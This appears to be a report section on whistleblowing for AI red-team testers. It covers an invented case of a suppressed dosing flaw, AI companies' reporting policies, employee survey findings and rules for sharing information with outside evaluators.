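A tester who reports a real danger may also have broken a rule, for example by mishandling a file. Ignoring the violation would be unfair to colleagues, and punishing it too harshly would look like retaliation. The company should first separate the two matters, with one person continuing to investigate the danger while another handles the violation. Nobody the report criticised should take part in either decision.

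The tester then gets a written accusation that sets out the rule as it stood at the time, what the tester did, the evidence and the penalty under consideration. Five working days is a reasonable time to reply, with help from a colleague or lawyer and access to the relevant messages. Tomek Korbak says he got no written reason when OpenAI dismissed him. If the company fears that secrets are leaking, it can suspend the tester's access but keep paying their full salary while it hears the reply.

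Before anyone chooses a penalty, the personnel department lists similar violations from the past three years and what happened to each person. If the others got a reminder, the tester who made the report should get one too, unless the decision-maker can explain in writing why this case is worse. A young company with no comparable cases could give the facts to three managers from other departments, without naming the tester or mentioning the report, and ask what penalty they would choose. The managers may guess who the tester is, but they will still have to justify a harsh answer.

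A lawyer should also check whether the violation was part of a protected disclosure. If the tester copied a log to show it to a regulator, the law may protect some of that conduct from punishment.

### Ten working days at Linden

Linden, an invented company, is twelve working days from launching an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Hana, one of Linden's testers, found that the assistant doubled a child's dose in three of 60 attempts and rated the flaw critical. Her manager, Victor, lowered the rating to moderate after a call from the head of the product unit. Hana objected. A week later, Victor drafted a review that rated her "below expectations" because of three late reports. The review is still pending when she goes to the red team's leader.

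| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The leader writes down Hana's report and sends it to Omar, a compliance officer under the chief risk officer. IT copies the evidence, including Victor's draft review |
| 2 | Omar acknowledges the report and promises an answer by day 9 |
| 3 | Omar tells Victor and the product head about the complaint. Victor can't finish the review without a second reviewer, Ingrid from finance |
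| 4 | A tester from another product gets the doubled dose in four of 80 attempts |
| 5 | Hana, afraid of losing access, emails a test log to her private address |
| 6 | The security department sends her the rule and the evidence, and asks for a reply within five working days |
| 7 | The product head argues that a pharmacist checks every dose. Omar finds that this is true in shops but not in the home app |
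| 8 | Hana admits sending the log, explains why and deletes it |
| 9 | The chief risk officer restores the critical rating and delays the home app. Omar sends Hana the reasons and tells her how to appeal |
| 10 | Ingrid decides on the review, and the personnel department decides on the log |

Ingrid finds that two of the three reports were late because the builds arrived late, and that Victor rated colleagues with similar delays as meeting expectations. She changes Hana's rating to match theirs but keeps a comment about the third report, which was late through Hana's own fault. Hana also gets a written reminder, as did each of the seven other employees who had emailed themselves work files in the past three years.

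Victor drafted the review before Hana made her report, but that doesn't clear him, because she had already disputed the rating with him. Still, Linden shouldn't cancel the review merely because Hana reported a danger, or anyone expecting a bad review would have a reason to make a report. If all three delays had been Hana's fault and Victor had been equally strict with others, Ingrid should have approved the poor rating, even though Hana was right about the dose.

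### What AI companies have published

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its non-disparagement agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In January 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published their policies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

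Much of what is known about the unpublished policies comes from the companies' own answers to a survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Some details below may have changed since.

| Company | Who is covered | Anonymity | Who examines a report | Figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Anonymous line that allows replies | The compliance team, with subject experts | None |
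| Anthropic | Employees, board members and apparently research partners; in the survey, also former employees, contractors and suppliers | Anonymous reporting through an outside firm's tool | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer | Informal, in a review with METR |
| Google DeepMind | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners and people who help a whistleblower | Anonymous, with technical protection | Staff who need no management approval to investigate | None |
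| xAI | Employees, under its safety framework | Anonymous, with no technical protection specified | Staff who need no management approval to investigate | None |

AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, but the policy handles misconduct and safety concerns separately, and only the misconduct procedure includes deadlines and formal investigations. When a tester reports a safety concern, such as a gap in red-teaming, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. The team can take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. This process is reasonable for an honest disagreement about risk but weak for a complaint that somebody hid a finding. A tester with evidence of that should report it as an intentional violation of policy,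 which OpenAI counts as misconduct.

AIWI reviewed the earlier version with outside specialists and judged that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no figures on how well the system works and little detail on the compliance team's independence. It also doubts that the promises against retaliation give employees an enforceable right beyond what the law already provides.

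Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness. In 2025 the Responsible Scaling Officer also helped decide whether to deploy a model, so a tester who believes a release broke the policy may be reporting it to someone who approved that release. The president receives complaints about the officer's behaviour, but a board member would be further from the decision. But AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company as the first frontier developer to promise to monitor and review its whistleblowing system.

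In the survey, Google DeepMind made the strongest promises on timing. It said it would acknowledge a report within seven days and give an outcome within 90, and that staff could go to the board or a regulator if it missed a deadline. It described its policy as public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) didn't accept the code as a public-facing policy. Staff will find it harder to hold the company to these deadlines if the public can't read them.

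xAI told the institute that its policy explicitly covered only violations of the law. Yet its safety framework also promises anonymous reporting of "noncompliance", with protection from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that promise at 75% for a culture of speaking up, while calling it light on details, which seems generous for a couple of sentences.

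The four companies did not list any concrete remedies, such as reinstatement or compensation, for people who suffer retaliation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies and gave none of them points for training staff in their whistleblowing systems or having outsiders certify those systems.

### What employees know and expect

A good whistleblowing policy does little for testers who don't know it exists. In AIWI's anonymous survey of employees at leading AI companies, as summarised by Labenz, most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that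 every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

Neither Ganz and Koch nor Wilson and colleagues give the sample size, which matters most for the unanimous answer. If ten people responded, about a quarter of all employees could still trust the government, even if the sample was random. With 100 respondents, about 3% could. The sample probably wasn't random. An organisation that helps whistleblowers is likely to reach people who already have worries, although the most frightened may not answer. Koch founded AIWI, and Labenz donates to it. Wilson and colleagues were already quoting answers in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, so the results don't show how employees see that law.

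AIWI has since designed a longer survey with Coventry University for employees of six companies, including Microsoft and Meta. To filter out impostors, it has questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer. Respondents can skip any question, even the one about their employer. This protects them but will make it hard to compare companies, though AIWI says it doesn't intend to compare them.

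Executives may not notice when employees feel unsafe reporting harmful AI behaviour. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at businesses in general. Three in ten employees felt unsafe reporting such behaviour, while 90% of executives thought that employees were comfortable doing so.

A red team's leader can ask each tester where they would take a finding that had been suppressed and who would respond. If testers don't know, everyone should be trained, so that taking the course doesn't single anyone out. A former insider told AIWI that managers at one company were automatically notified when someone took the whistleblowing course, so signing up could itself make managers suspect that an employee planned to report something.

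Some specialists would advise testers to avoid internal channels altogether. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. But about three quarters of the people who won SEC awards had also reported internally first, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reporters even if reporting internally carried no extra risk. Some extra risk is still likely, because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about. The company can reduce that risk by paying for a few hours with an independent lawyer, who bills without naming the tester.

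### Rules for outside evaluators

Testers who work with outside evaluators can get into trouble even if they haven't reported anyone. OpenAI protects reports to authorities, but lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. METR is an outside evaluator, not an authority, so employees who talk to it have to rely on other rules for protection. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with such organisations.

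Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a company under voluntary rules shares what it wants and hides the rest. They contrast OpenAI's promise of more access for evaluators with its dismissal of METR's technical contact less than three weeks later. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out. Clear written rules would have made it easier to tell whether the contact had done his job or overstepped his role.

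A company has good reasons for secrecy. Evaluators may work with its competitors, a leaked attack can help criminals, and early results are often wrong. Customers' data and suppliers' secrets aren't the company's to give away. If every employee could decide what an evaluator needed to know, the company couldn't promise confidentiality to anyone.

Evaluators need more than approved documents. They also need to hear about failed tests, missing logs and disagreements among staff, which a company is least likely to volunteer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that employees with confidentiality agreements may fear breaking them when they talk to reviewers. It suggests that managers tell employees what they should share, and that reviewers hold private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous.

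Both interests are easier to protect if the rules depend on the kind of information. Wilson and colleagues make a useful distinction between training techniques, which can be trade secrets, and the results of safety tests, which may not be. A company might start with these rules:

| Information | Who may share it | Channel | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods, results and failures | Any tester on the project | Shared workspace and project calls | None |
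| Views on the quality of testing | Any employee the evaluator interviews | Private interview without managers | None |
| Model designs and training methods | The technical contact | A company computer that blocks copying | One of two named executives |
| Customers' data, model weights and weapons instructions | A named security officer | A secure room, only if the evaluation requires it | An executive and a lawyer |

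Both sides should keep the messages in the shared workspace for several years and turn off automatic deletion, so that the evaluator's copies can protect an employee whom the company accuses of saying too much. Few employees would write that their manager hid a result where the manager can read it, but they might say so in an interview, so the company shouldn't receive the evaluator's interview notes. In return, the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement and lets the company check the final report for secrets. The company can ask for a passage to be removed but can't change a conclusion. The published report should note any removal that the evaluator disputes.

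Requests for an exception need a written answer within one working day. If the approver doesn't reply, the request goes to the chief risk officer and is not treated as approved. The company should log refusals with reasons, since many poorly justified refusals would show that it mostly isn't providing the access it promised. Employees also need to know what they can do without permission, such as discussing published research with a friend at another laboratory.

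An incident like the Hugging Face breach can suddenly make many of these rules impractical. The company should decide in advance who may change them, for example the chief risk officer together with a lawyer. Each change needs a number, a time and an expiry date within two weeks, and it must reach everyone on the investigation, including the evaluators. It applies only to messages sent afterwards. Anyone on the response team should also be free to tell a victim whatever is necessary to stop an attack, as long as they record it within 24 hours.

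Finally, the evaluator needs someone else to report to if the company ignores its warning. Ganz and Koch point out that confidentiality agreements can forbid an evaluator from reporting a danger to the company's board or a regulator. The contract should permit both. A company worried about false alarms can ask the evaluator to tell the board first, except when serious harm is imminent.

### Signs that the system is failing

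An empty register may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to report it. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Well-run companies may attract more reports, but the result is still a good reason not to treat an empty register as a success. In a small team, though, one year without reports shows little. If each of six testers had a 10% chance of having something serious to report in a year, the team would have no reports in about 53% of years. Three years in a row without reports would happen only about 15% of the time, so by then the leader should start asking why.

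It is a worse sign if the only reports come from people who are leaving. They may have known about a danger for months and waited until a manager could no longer affect their pay. The leader can ask them when they first noticed the problem and why they said nothing at the time.

Keating (2026), in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, links the rise in anonymous reports to job insecurity and fear of retaliation. Public disclosures in AI show a similar pattern. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. AIWI selected the cases, so they are not a full count. Inside a company, a better anonymous line will also raise the share of anonymous reports. The leader should worry when the number of named reports falls at the same time.

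Late answers are easier to measure, because the handler can record how many reports got an answer by the promised date and how long the slowest took. It is also worth checking whether the handler has ever agreed with a tester, and how many people who filed reports left within a year compared with their colleagues. If a report reaches a regulator or a journalist without going through the company first, the leader should find out whether the tester knew about the internal channel. Most people in the named cases that AIWI studied had tried internal channels before going outside.

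Staff will trust these figures more if they can see them. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A red team of six can't publish its own figures without exposing people, but the company can combine figures from several departments or years.
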